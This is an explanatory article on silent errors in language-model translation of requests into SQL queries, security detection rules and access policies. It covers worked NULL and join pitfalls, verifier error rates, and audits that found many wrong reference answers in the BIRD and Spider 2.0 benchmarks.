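# Silent errors when language models translate intent into formal queries and rules

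## What a silent error is, and why a computer does not report it

Databases, security monitors and access-control systems take instructions in formal languages, which have a fixed grammar and an exact meaning. Many people who need something from these systems cannot write the languages they use. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can translate for them. A person types a request in ordinary English, and the model returns formal text that the system can run.

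When the model returns text that breaks the grammar, the system rejects it, and the person sees an error message and tries again. The harder case is a silent error, where the text runs without an error message but means something other than what the person asked for. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) describe such "silent failures" in database queries and point out that a wrong query often returns data plausible enough for the user to accept and act on.

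### Queries, detection rules and access policies

SQL is the standard language for asking questions of a relational database, which stores data in tables of rows and columns. An SQL query describes the rows to fetch, or the figure to compute from them, such as last month's sales by region. Analysts, managers and others who need answers from an organisation's data often do not know SQL.

A detection rule is a standing query over security logs. An organisation's computers record each program that starts, each logon and each change to a file, and monitoring software tests every new record against the rule. A match raises an alert for a security analyst to investigate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reproduces a rule that matches when somebody runs the Windows program certutil with its "encode" option, which an intruder can use to disguise a file before smuggling it out.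 Security teams write many of their rules in Sigma, a vendor-neutral format that other software converts into a particular product's query language, such as Microsoft's KQL.

An access policy specifies who may do what in a shared system, such as who may approve a payment, open a medical record or delete a photo album. Developers and administrators need one for almost every application with more than one user, and they usually start from a written requirement. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products. A Cedar policy set consists of permit rules and forbid rules. The system allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does, and it denies all other requests.

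### Valid and correct

A formal text is *valid* if the language's parser and type checker accept it. The parser checks the grammar, and the type checker looks for undefined names and operations that make no sense, such as comparing a date with a person. A text is *correct* if it means what the person asked for on every possible input, not only on the data at hand.

Cedar's validator shows what the first kind of check can and cannot do. It compares a policy with a schema, which lists the application's types of user, resource and action. It catches misspelt attributes and can warn about a policy that could not apply to any request. But as Cutler and colleagues note, it cannot be used to answer deeper questions about how a policy behaves.

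Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of an error that a computer does not report. A company lets its finance managers make payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices. Managers working from the corporate network may skip the invoice approval, but business hours still apply to them. An obvious way to write this is one permit rule for approved invoices during business hours and another for the corporate network. Every name in the policy exists and the grammar is correct. But one matching permit rule is enough to allow a payment, so a manager on the corporate network can now issue payments at midnight without an approved invoice.

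### Errors that add and errors that drop

Treating the meaning of a formal text as a set helps to compare meanings exactly. For an access policy, this is the permit set, which contains all the requests the policy allows. Two policies with entirely different wording mean the same thing if their permit sets are equal. For a detection rule, it is the set of log records the rule matches. That set can change while the rule looks almost the same. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a maintainer had added one more program to an existing list of exceptions in a rule that detects the theft of passwords from memory. The rule had the same number of conditions as before, but it no longer matched any access by that program.

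The rows that a SQL query returns depend on the data, so the query's meaning is a mapping from each possible database to the rows the query would return, including how many times each row appears.

An addition is anything in the actual set G but not in the intended set W, and an omission is anything in W but not in G. The payment policy only adds requests, and the longer exception list only drops records. A query that returns the wrong total does both, since the right row is missing and a wrong one is in its place. Whether an error adds or omits items largely determines whether anybody notices it.

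| | Members wrongly added | Members wrongly dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | Extra rows or an inflated figure; a reader notices only with some idea of the right answer | Missing rows or a figure that is too low; the same |
| Detection rule | False alarms, which land in an analyst's queue | Missed attacks, which produce no alert |
| Access policy | Access that nobody approved, which produces no complaint | Blocked users, who complain |

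In *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) draw on their experience with large web applications. When a system denies somebody a legitimate request, an administrator reconfigures it by hand. Excess permission stays in place until a permission review, an in-house team of mock attackers or a real incident exposes it. In one published server image that they tested, the administrator had added database files and a rule to block public access to them. The rule blocked file names ending in ".sql" but not the compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz", which held user data and the administrator's account details. No one had been refused that file, so there was no reason to check the rule. In a far larger case cited in *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), the bank Capital One discovered a breach affecting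 more than 100 million people four months after the original misconfiguration.

Detection rules draw complaints when they raise too many false alerts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite measurements from one security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 per cent corresponded to real attacks. Analysts respond by writing exceptions into the noisy rules. Over nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a large public collection of Sigma rules, maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Many of those exceptions were surely reasonable, so the count doesn't measure error, but it does show that the pressure is towards narrower rules. Complaints lead people to widen access policies and narrow detection rules, and in both cases the change that helps an attacker draws no complaint. This pattern arose without language models, and a model that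 writes rules faster adds to the number that nobody checks.

### A query that returns nothing

In this constructed example of a silent error, a shop keeps two tables. One order came from a guest who has no account, so its customer number is NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value.

**customers**

| id | name |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amara |
| 2 | Bo |
| 3 | Chen |
| 4 | Dalia |

**orders**

| id | customer_id | order_date |
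|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 2025-03-04 |
| 102 | 2 | 2024-11-20 |
| 103 | 3 | 2025-08-09 |
| 104 | NULL | 2025-06-15 |

The request is "List the customers with no order in 2025." Bo last ordered in 2024 and Dalia never has, so the right result is Bo and Dalia. A model might write this query:

```sql
SELECT name
FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (
  SELECT customer_id
  FROM orders
  WHERE order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
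);
```

The query reads almost word for word like the request. It is valid and runs, but it returns no rows. A manager who sees the empty list could well conclude that every customer ordered something in 2025.

The inner query returns the customer IDs on the 2025 orders, which are 1, 3 and NULL. The database treats NOT IN as a chain of comparisons, so a customer passes only if their ID differs from 1, from 3 and from NULL. SQL has three truth values (true, false and unknown), and any ordinary comparison with NULL is unknown.

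| Customer | Differs from 1 | Differs from 3 | Differs from NULL | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara (1) | false | true | unknown | false |
| Bo (2) | true | true | unknown | unknown |
| Chen (3) | true | false | unknown | false |
| Dalia (4) | true | true | unknown | unknown |

A WHERE clause keeps a row only if the condition is true. The condition is unknown for Bo and Dalia, so the query drops them along with the others. The result would be empty even with a million customers.

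The SQL standard prescribes this behaviour, so it is not a fault in the database. *Row and Array Comparisons*, a page in the PostgreSQL manual, gives the result in such cases as null, "not true as one might naively expect". The database blog boringSQL traces the behaviour through PostgreSQL's source code and finds that the parser does not treat NULL specially; the empty result follows from the ordinary rules for AND. A change that developers merged in March 2026 for PostgreSQL 19 makes some NOT IN queries faster, but only where the database can prove that no NULL can occur, and it does not change the results.

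What the query really asks becomes plainer in a rewriting from *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025), which spells out the hidden checks for NULL. Applied to the shop, it asks for the customers for whom no 2025 order carries their number *and no 2025 order lacks a number*. Nobody wanted that extra condition. The usual remedy is NOT EXISTS, which keeps a customer if the database finds no matching order:

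```sql
SELECT name
FROM customers c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM orders o
  WHERE o.customer_id = c.id
    AND o.order_date BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'
);
```

This returns Bo and Dalia. Reading the first query carefully may not be enough to catch the mistake, because people who work with databases tend to expect something else from NOT IN. For *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users* (2022), Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues asked 175 volunteers, mostly practitioners, to put together the answer they would like for several queries on data with NULLs. For a NOT IN query, 84.5 per cent wanted more rows than SQL returns and 15.4 per cent wanted the rows it does return. For NOT EXISTS, 78.3 per cent wanted the rows SQL returns. One participant wrote that the trap "does nail people in real life, fairly often".

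Testing may not catch the error either. Without the guest order, both queries return Bo and Dalia, so the NOT IN version could pass every test and start returning wrong results months later, when the first guest places an order.

### Why no program can compare the query with the request

A compiler can't catch the error because it can't compare the query with the intention. It has only the query, the tables and the rules of SQL, and by those rules the empty result is correct. The intention exists only in an English sentence, which doesn't specify an exact set of rows. Even this short sentence leaves open, for instance, whether a cancelled order counts as an order.

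*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) contrasts silent errors with memory bugs, in which a program writes data outside the space reserved for it. When a memory bug occurs, the program crashes or a testing tool raises an alarm, so nobody has to state what the program was for to show that something is wrong. But if one user can read another user's record, that is a defect only if somebody meant to prevent it, and in a shared calendar such access may be the main purpose.

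A verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects a generated query, rule or policy, therefore needs a source for the intention. It can interpret the English sentence itself, as a second language model would, but then it can misread the sentence too. Alternatively, someone can write the intention down formally. Benchmarks do this with a reference query or policy that counts as the right answer (papers often call it "gold"). In everyday use there is no reference, because a person who had one would not need the model.

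### What a computer can decide once there is a reference

Comparing two formal texts is a mathematical problem, and its difficulty depends on the language. *Bound to be Complete* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines two SQL queries as equivalent if they return identical results on every possible database. Whether two queries are equivalent is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair.

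Two types of tools can still give partial answers. A sound tool never certifies two queries as equivalent when they differ, but it fails to certify some equivalent pairs, usually without explaining why. A complete tool, as researchers in this field use the term, looks for a counterexample, which is a set of small tables on which the two queries give different results. A counterexample proves that the queries differ. If the tool finds none, the queries agree on all tables up to the size limit of the search, but they could still differ on larger ones.

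The tool that Ding and colleagues built, SQLUTION, turns each query into a function f(t) that gives the number of times a row t appears in the result. In their example, one query combines the hotels below four stars with the hotels cheaper than 500, keeping duplicates, and the other returns only the hotels below four stars:

- f₁(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4] + hotel(t) × [price < 500]
- f₂(t) = hotel(t) × [star < 4]

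Here hotel(t) is the number of times t occurs in the table, and a bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The two functions differ by hotel(t) × [price < 500], so a table with a single hotel priced below 500 is a counterexample. On 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider, a benchmark for translating English into SQL, SQLUTION handled every pair, including the 271 in which the queries differ. Polygon, an older tool of the same type, supported 716 of the pairs. The search for a counterexample to the two customer queries above would be short, because one customer and one guest order from 2025 are enough to make their results differ.

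Cedar's designers kept the language small enough to avoid the problem. It has no general loops, and a program can translate any policy that passes validation into a restricted kind of logical formula. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such a formula can be true, then compares two sets of policies for all requests at once. Cutler and colleagues demonstrate this on a to-do list application. The original policies let every user create lists and view their own, but forbid interns from creating any. A rewritten version blocks interns from both actions. The solver finds a request that the two versions answer differently, in which Aaron, an intern, tries to view his own lists. Adding one condition to the rewritten version restores the lost permission.

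The solver can also test one direction at a time, which distinguishes an error that allows extra requests from one that leaves some out. Zhou and colleagues use such one-sided checks as "ceilings" and "floors" on what a policy allows. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports that analysis queries about example applications took under 20 milliseconds to generate and under 40 to solve, and that computer-checked proofs show the analyses fit Cedar's rules. Amazon has released tools of this kind to the public (AWS, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*). The guarantee covers only how the two policies compare, so if the reference misstates what the company wanted, a policy that matches it perfectly is wrong in the same way.

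Sigma rules seem closer to Cedar than to SQL in this respect, because a basic rule tests the fields of one record at a time, without using earlier records.

### Execution accuracy and the two error rates

Because SQL queries can't in general be checked for full equivalence, most benchmarks use execution accuracy, the share of generated queries whose result equals the reference query's result on one test database. Alrashed and colleagues discuss a benchmark question about the number of cities in Orange County, Virginia. The reference query counts the rows that have a city, while their system counted the distinct cities. The two results agree because every city in Orange County appears once. In Loudoun County, which has 36 rows but only 16 cities, the reference query would return 36. Execution accuracy can therefore pass a wrong query when the test data don't expose the error, or fail a correct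 one when the reference query is faulty.

Verifiers need measures of their own, because a verifier can make two different mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries that it lets through. The false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that it turns away. Suppose a model writes 100 queries, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and a verifier sorts them as follows:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
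|---|---|---|
| **Query is correct (80)** | 72, rightly accepted | 8, false rejections |
| **Query is wrong (20)** | 5, false acceptances | 15, rightly rejected |

The false acceptance rate is 5 out of 20, or 25 per cent, and the false rejection rate is 8 out of 80, or 10 per cent. Of the 77 queries that reach the user, 5 are wrong, or about 6.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent before the check. That figure also depends on how accurate the model is, so the same verifier would let through more errors from a weaker model. Neither rate is enough to judge a verifier alone, because a verifier can avoid all false rejections by accepting everything, or all false acceptances by rejecting everything.

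Measuring both rates also requires knowing which queries are correct. Alrashed and colleagues used execution accuracy to label queries as correct or incorrect, as is common, so when a verifier rightly rejected a faulty reference query, they counted it as a false rejection.

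## SQL that runs and answers a different question

Researchers mostly use public benchmarks to test how well models write SQL. BIRD pairs English questions about databases with reference queries, and most of the error studies below use its development set of 1,534 questions. Spider 2.0 uses larger databases from real applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. XLANG Lab, which runs the benchmark, notes that the queries often exceed 100 lines.

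Scores on both BIRD and Spider 2.0 have risen quickly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, reported in late August that the best score on BIRD's leaderboard had risen from just under 70 per cent in 2024 to 82 per cent, and that general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 can reach the mid-80s. People score 92.96 per cent on BIRD. Zhu and colleagues then trained a single model to exceed the human score, using examples that experts had checked. For Spider 2.0, Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, cite a top leaderboard score of 96.7 per cent in May 2026.

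At 96.7 per cent accuracy, about one question in 30 is still marked wrong, though some of those failures come from errors in the benchmark. Alrashed and colleagues traced more than two-thirds of apparent failures on three older benchmarks to flawed reference answers. The scores also don't separate silent failures from visible ones, because execution accuracy counts a query that crashes the same as one that returns the wrong rows.

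### How many wrong queries raise an error

The published error breakdowns come from older models. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes of CodeS, a model trained for SQL. On BIRD, 658 of its 667 wrong queries (98.7 per cent) ran without an error. On Spider, the predecessor of Spider 2.0, 168 of its 170 wrong queries did.

In *ErrorLLM*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a similar figure. They report that only 3 per cent of wrong queries raise a warning, meaning that the query fails to run. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 55.87 per cent of the questions in BIRD's development set correctly, which leaves about 677 wrong queries. A check for execution failures caught 2.95 per cent of these, or about 20.

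There is little reason to expect a larger share of current models' errors to be visible. A system that can run its own query will try again when it gets an error message, which removes the mistakes that produce messages and leaves the silent ones. In one experiment by Kanchinadam and colleagues, all 150 queries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote were valid, yet many gave conflicting answers to the same question.

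### What the mistakes are

Liu and colleagues paired 2,018 questions with SQL queries, of which 1,019 are correct and 999 are wrong. The questions come from BIRD, and three older systems wrote the queries. Two doctoral students independently labelled each mistake, and a third expert helped settle disagreements. The labels fall into nine categories with 31 subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories | Example of a mistake |
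|---|---|---|
| Attribute (column) | 3 | Returning the wrong column |
| Table | 5 | Joining a table that the question doesn't need |
| Value | 2 | Searching for "timmothy" when the table has "Timmothy" |
| Operator | 2 | "Greater than" in place of "at least" |
| Condition | 4 | Leaving out a filter |
| Function | 7 | Averaging over the wrong rows |
| Clause | 2 | Forgetting to group or sort |
| Subquery | 3 | Returning a student's number when the question asks for the name |
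| Other | 3 | Failing to remove duplicates |

Column and table mistakes are the most frequent. One BIRD question asks for the full names of at least five superheroes with blue eyes, but BIRD's own reference query returns the column `superheroname`, although the table also has `full_name`. The result is a list of five names, so a reader who doesn't know the characters has no reason to doubt it.

A missing filter is harder to spot when the question only implies it. For a request to list students and their grades in the Database course, Liu and colleagues count a query as wrong if it includes students who have no grade yet, even though nothing in the request refers to them.

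Date ranges can go wrong at their boundaries. The query about customers in the previous section selected orders `BETWEEN '2025-01-01' AND '2025-12-31'`, which works because the column holds only dates. If it also held the time of day, the range would end at midnight at the *start* of 31 December and miss orders placed later that day. Date formats can cause larger errors. In another example from Liu and colleagues, the request is for courses that started after 1 January 2023, but the query compares the start date with "01/01/23" when the database uses the form "2023-01-01". Some databases store dates as text and compare them character by character, so any date that begins with a 1 or a 2 counts as later than "01/01/23" and the filter returns every course.

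Joins combine rows from two tables, and the type of join determines what happens to rows without a match. Suppose someone asks for all students and their grades, including students who have taken no courses. An inner join keeps only students with a matching row in the enrolment table, so it drops those who have taken no courses, even though the user asked to include them. A left join keeps them and leaves the grade empty.

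### A join that inflates revenue

A join can also repeat rows and make a total too high. In this constructed example, the shop from the previous section records the amount of each order and lets customers pay in instalments.

**orders**

| id | amount |
|---|---|
| 101 | 120 |
| 102 | 80 |
| 103 | 50 |
| 104 | 70 |

**payments**

| order_id | paid |
|---|---|
| 101 | 40 |
| 101 | 40 |
| 101 | 40 |
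| 102 | 80 |
| 103 | 25 |
| 103 | 25 |

The manager asks, "What is our total revenue from paid orders?" Nobody has paid for order 104, so the right answer is 120 + 80 + 50 = 250. A model might write:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders o
JOIN payments p ON p.order_id = o.id;
```

The join leaves out order 104, but it returns one row for every matching pair of an order and a payment. Each row contains the full order amount.

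| Order | Amount | Matching payments | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 120 | 3 | 360 |
| 102 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| 103 | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| 104 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **540** |

The query therefore adds each order's amount once for every payment on that order. It returns 540, more than double the true revenue.

A tempting repair is `SUM(DISTINCT o.amount)`, which adds each different amount once. On these tables it returns 250. But if another customer places and pays for an order of 80, the result stays at 250 when it should be 330, because the database now treats two orders of 80 as one. A safer query uses the payments only to decide whether an order counts:

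```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1
  FROM payments p
  WHERE p.order_id = o.id
);
```

If every order in the test data was paid for in a single payment, all three queries can return the same figure. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks with a single fixed database often miss errors that appear only when the data contains duplicates or missing values. The paper's tool generates additional databases to find a counterexample, and here one order with two payments would be enough.

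### The same data in ten schemas

Column and table mistakes depend on a database's schema, which is the design of its tables and columns. The same facts can be stored under many schemas. Kanchinadam and colleagues tested whether a model's answers change when only the schema changes.

The researchers turned one design for a social media site, with accounts, creators, streamers, live streams, clips and channels, into ten PostgreSQL schemas. For example, one schema keeps all accounts in a single table with an account-type column, while another has separate tables for creators, streamers and subscribers. The researchers filled all ten with the same data and put the same 15 questions to four models. Each time, they supplied the schema and asked for only the columns the answer needed. They then compared the results for every pair of schemas, or 45 comparisons per question. A second experiment used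 a retail business, with less ambiguous questions and some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Model family | Agreement between schemas, social media | Agreement between schemas, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

Some of the disagreement comes from queries that failed to run. But on the social media data, about a third of Claude's pairs disagreed, and all the queries in those pairs ran without an error message.

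Several of the mistakes have the same form as the examples above. One question is how often consumers have viewed each creator's content. In one schema, creators have their own table. Another schema puts them in a table with all other accounts but still has a separate table for streamers, who are a subset of creators. The query for the second schema joined through the streamers' table and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843, omitting nearly half of the creators. In another case, Claude had to count the clips made from each live stream in a schema that mixes live streams with other live content. Its query left out the filter on type and returned about 2,000 extra rows. Gemini made a mistake that is easier to catch when it named NULL as the host with the most live streams, with 2,000.

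Two queries can agree and both be wrong, and a single dataset may hide a difference between them, so the study may miss errors. It may also count some disagreements that aren't errors. The question "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" doesn't specify whether to list streams with no clips, and Claude's queries included them in one schema and left them out in another. Seven of the 15 social media questions ask for a top 50, where a tie for last place can make two correct queries return different lists.

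Schema structure can't explain every error either. DeepSeek was asked which subscribers follow a creator who owns more than one channel, using two schemas whose tables for that question had the same structure. It got the question right with one schema and wrong with the other. The wrong query added up the channels of all the creators a person follows, so it would include somebody who follows two creators with one channel each. Kanchinadam and colleagues did not compare repeated attempts on the same schema, which would have shown how much a model's answers vary when the schema stays the same.

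Adding the database's original design to the prompt improved agreement somewhat, but the inconsistencies remained. The paper suggests generating a query for each of several equivalent schemas and treating different results as a reason for suspicion. This check would catch a model that is inconsistent, but not one that misreads the question the same way every time.

### Detecting errors without a reference query

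The simplest way to check a query without a reference is to ask a language model whether it is correct. Liu and colleagues gave their 2,018 pairs to six models, the newest from around the start of 2025. On average, the models judged 75.16 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both judged queries with 76.81 per cent accuracy but made very different mistakes. GPT-4o accepted 15 per cent of the wrong queries and rejected 31 per cent of the right ones, while Gemini accepted 33 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected 14 per cent of the right ones. With Gemini, users would face fewer false alarms but be misled more often.

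The models did worse when they had to name the type of mistake. They recognised a missing explicit filter in 36 to 71 per cent of cases. None of the six identified a wrong type of join, the mistake that drops students without courses, and the best identified fewer than 7 per cent of the errors in removing duplicates. A model could still have rejected such a query for another reason, but its explanation would not have helped anyone fix it.

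#### Signals from the database

*SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 warning signs. Nine come from the database and the structure of the query, without a language model. They include a condition that no row satisfies, an abnormal result, a join between columns that don't belong together, and a join that uses more tables than necessary. The other five come from a single call to a language model, which checks, for instance, whether the question is ambiguous and whether the query follows the supplied notes.

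One example is a BIRD question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The right answer is 26. The generated query returned 0 because it searched for "jesenik" without the capital letter and for the gender "Female" where the database has "F". The query also matched client numbers with account numbers, which are unrelated, so correcting only the two more conspicuous errors would give 23, a wrong answer that is more believable than 0.

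No single sign is reliable enough on its own. For example, an unnecessary inner join does no harm if each row has exactly one match in the added table. Otherwise, the join drops rows with no match and repeats rows with several, as with the payments above. SQLens therefore uses a technique called weak supervision, which estimates how much to trust each sign from how the signs agree and disagree across many queries. This doesn't require queries that people have labelled as right or wrong.

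How well SQLens detects errors depends on which system wrote the query. Gong and colleagues tested it on several SQL-writing systems, all built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It caught 76 per cent of the errors made by DIN-SQL, which answered only 39 per cent of questions correctly, but 45 per cent of those made by CHESS, which answered 68 per cent correctly. One reason is that CHESS made fewer crude mistakes. When SQLens flagged an abnormal result, the query was almost always wrong, but it raised this flag for 37 per cent of DIN-SQL's errors and only 13 per cent of CHESS's. Current models are more accurate than either system, so such signs would probably catch a smaller share of their errors than these 2025 detection rates suggest.

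#### Detectors trained on mistakes

Hong and colleagues built ErrorLLM, a system that learns from examples of wrong queries. To get these examples, they altered correct queries in controlled ways and had a language model label real mistakes. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, to output one or more of 12 error types or a marker for "no error". Fixed rules run first and flag errors such as the value "Complete" in a column that contains only "Completed". In their test, the rules never flagged a correct query, but alone they found only 6.5 per cent of the wrong ones.

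The published figures allow a rough comparison on the two error rates. The rows cover different sets of queries, so only those with the same entry in the second column are directly comparable.

| Verifier | Queries it checked | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | NL2SQL-BUGs | 15% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NL2SQL-BUGs | 33% | 14% |
| Self-correction prompt | GPT-4o's queries on BIRD | 70% | 15% |
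| ErrorLLM | GPT-4o's queries on BIRD | 24% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yes or no | CHESS's queries on BIRD | 84% | 7% |
| SQLens | CHESS's queries on BIRD | 55% | 19% |

ErrorLLM misses far fewer errors than the self-correction prompt, with almost the same rate of false rejections. This advantage comes partly from familiarity with the benchmark, because the researchers made ErrorLLM's training examples from BIRD's training questions.

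In *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) also test their detector, HeroSQL, on unfamiliar databases. HeroSQL first converts a query into a logical plan, the sequence of operations that produces the result, such as filter, then join, then add up. It then breaks each operation into a syntax tree of columns, values and comparisons. A neural network condenses this structure into a list of numbers, combines it with a similar list for the question, and outputs a probability that the query matches the question.

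Qiu and colleagues measure how often a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong query as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The better of two versions of the HeroSQL detector reached 63 per cent on BIRD, 69 on Spider, 70 on a set of questions about medical records and 64 on Spider 2.0. It beat the alternatives, but all of them used very small language models, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a large model would do. A detector that misranks about a third of such pairs can help decide which queries a person should check first, but it can't replace that person's review.

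#### When the repair causes the error

Many systems rewrite the queries they flag, which makes a false rejection more harmful. A person who gets a false alarm loses time on a second look, but a model tends to change the query anyway, turning a right answer into a silent error.

With the self-correction prompt, GPT-4o flagged 205 wrong queries and repaired 162 of them, but it also flagged about 126 correct queries. The net gain was only 36 correct answers out of 1,534, so it must have made practically all of those 126 wrong.

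Repair does more damage when the original queries are better, because there are more correct queries to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. Hong and colleagues repeated the test with OpenSearch-SQL, which scores 71.38 per cent on BIRD before any repair. The self-correction prompt lowered that to 61.28 per cent, and a dedicated repair system called SHARE lowered it to 66.10. ErrorLLM raised it slightly, to 72.29. SQLens also fixed more of CHESS's queries than it broke (40 against 12), partly because a final step compares the old and new versions and may keep the old one. GPT-4o's score rose from 51.43 to 53.19 per cent when HeroSQL chose which queries to revise, but fell to 49.09 with a plain prompt for finding errors.

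## Wrong reference answers in the BIRD and Spider 2.0 benchmarks

Most of the error rates in the previous section are only as reliable as the reference queries behind them. Jin, Choi and colleagues checked reference queries and found errors in 263 of 498 BIRD problems (52.8 per cent) and 80 of 121 Spider 2.0 problems (66.1 per cent). They presented the results in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* at the CIDR database conference in January 2026.

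The BIRD problems make up Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set. The Spider 2.0 problems come from Spider 2.0-Snow, a version that runs on the Snowflake data platform. Only 121 of its 547 problems had public reference queries.

### How the researchers inspected the problems

The researchers consulted the schema and compared each reference query with its question and any notes explaining a term or formula. They ran the whole query and also ran its subqueries separately to check the intermediate results. If a question required subject knowledge, they looked it up online and used language models as a cross-check.

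*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), a longer paper by the same four researchers, describes how they found the errors. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model first queried the database and wrote a report on each problem. Two of the researchers then independently checked every problem the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreement. On BIRD, the agent flagged 274 problems, and the researchers confirmed errors in 228. The other 35 problems with errors came from an earlier audit by the company Arcwise and from a search for the same mistakes elsewhere in each database.

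The researchers sorted the errors into four kinds. A problem can have more than one.

| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty) | Spider 2.0-Snow (80 faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the wording of the question | 77 | 39 |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | 152 | 44 |
| The query or the notes get a fact about the subject wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 20 |

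### Two wrong references

One Spider 2.0 question asks for a daily weather summary within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`, but Snowflake's function takes longitude first, so the query looks up the weather in north-western Ukraine. Both orders give valid coordinates, so the database doesn't raise an error.

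A BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The notes define this range with the line "Grades 1 through 12 means K-12", and the reference query sorts the schools by the column `Enrollment (K-12)`. But the K stands for kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could wrongly come first. A model that interprets K-12 correctly risks a lower score than one that follows the notes and repeats the mistake.

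Models make several of the other errors too. Four Spider 2.0 reference answers end a date range at the start of the last day and so miss the rest of that day. Another four count rows more than once after a join or a similar operation. Some BIRD reference answers use BETWEEN, which includes both end points, for questions that exclude them. In five questions about Californian schools, the reference answer also includes school districts, because a note in the schema had labelled as "unuseful" the column that distinguishes schools from districts.

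### How many references are wrong

The error rate of 52.8 per cent includes ambiguous questions even when the reference query is a reasonable reading of them, so it doesn't mean that half of BIRD's reference queries are wrong. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 problems from BIRD's development set, finding faults in 48 and changing the SQL in 41. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) reports changes to 132 of the 498 reference queries in a corrected edition of Mini-Dev. In an edition that leaves the questions and notes unchanged, the number is 80.

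*Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that more than 30 per cent of the question-and-query pairs in Spider and BIRD were wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues corrected 412 problems in BIRD's development set and released the corrected set as BIRD-clear (*MCI-SQL*, 2026).

| Audit | Problems | Share with an error |
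|---|---|---|
| Arcwise | 498, BIRD Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | 498, BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,534, BIRD development set | 26.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,534, BIRD development set | 50.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,147, Spider test set | 37.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | 121, Spider 2.0-Snow | 66.1% |

Two teams checked the same 498 problems and counted 161 and 263 errors, so the total depends on who checks and what they count as an error. Even the lower count is more than a quarter of the problems. The longer paper by Jin and colleagues gives an error rate of 62.8 per cent for Spider 2.0-Snow, based on a later version of the benchmark.

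### CHESS rises and OpenSearch-SQL falls

Jin and colleagues then ran five leading open-source systems on the original and corrected versions of their 100-problem sample. Four of the five scored higher on the corrected version, including CHESS, which rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from fourth place to first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from 71 to 69 per cent and from first place to third.

In 12 of the problems that CHESS gained, the researchers had changed only the reference query. CHESS's original queries matched the corrected reference in 11 of these, so those answers had been correct before the change.

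OpenSearch-SQL lost six problems where only the reference changed. In four of them, both the system and the human annotators had left out the keyword DISTINCT inside a count. A problem from BIRD's training set, which Zhu and Choi discuss, contains the same mistake. The question asks how many of the users who have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes are male. The reference query counts tweets, so a man with three popular tweets counts as three men. `COUNT(DISTINCT UserID)` would count him once. (The reference also sets the threshold at 10 likes instead of 1,000.)

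OpenSearch-SQL made the same mistake as the annotators, so its results matched theirs and the benchmark scored its wrong answers as correct. The same four problems had counted against CHESS, and they account for four of the nine points by which OpenSearch-SQL originally led.

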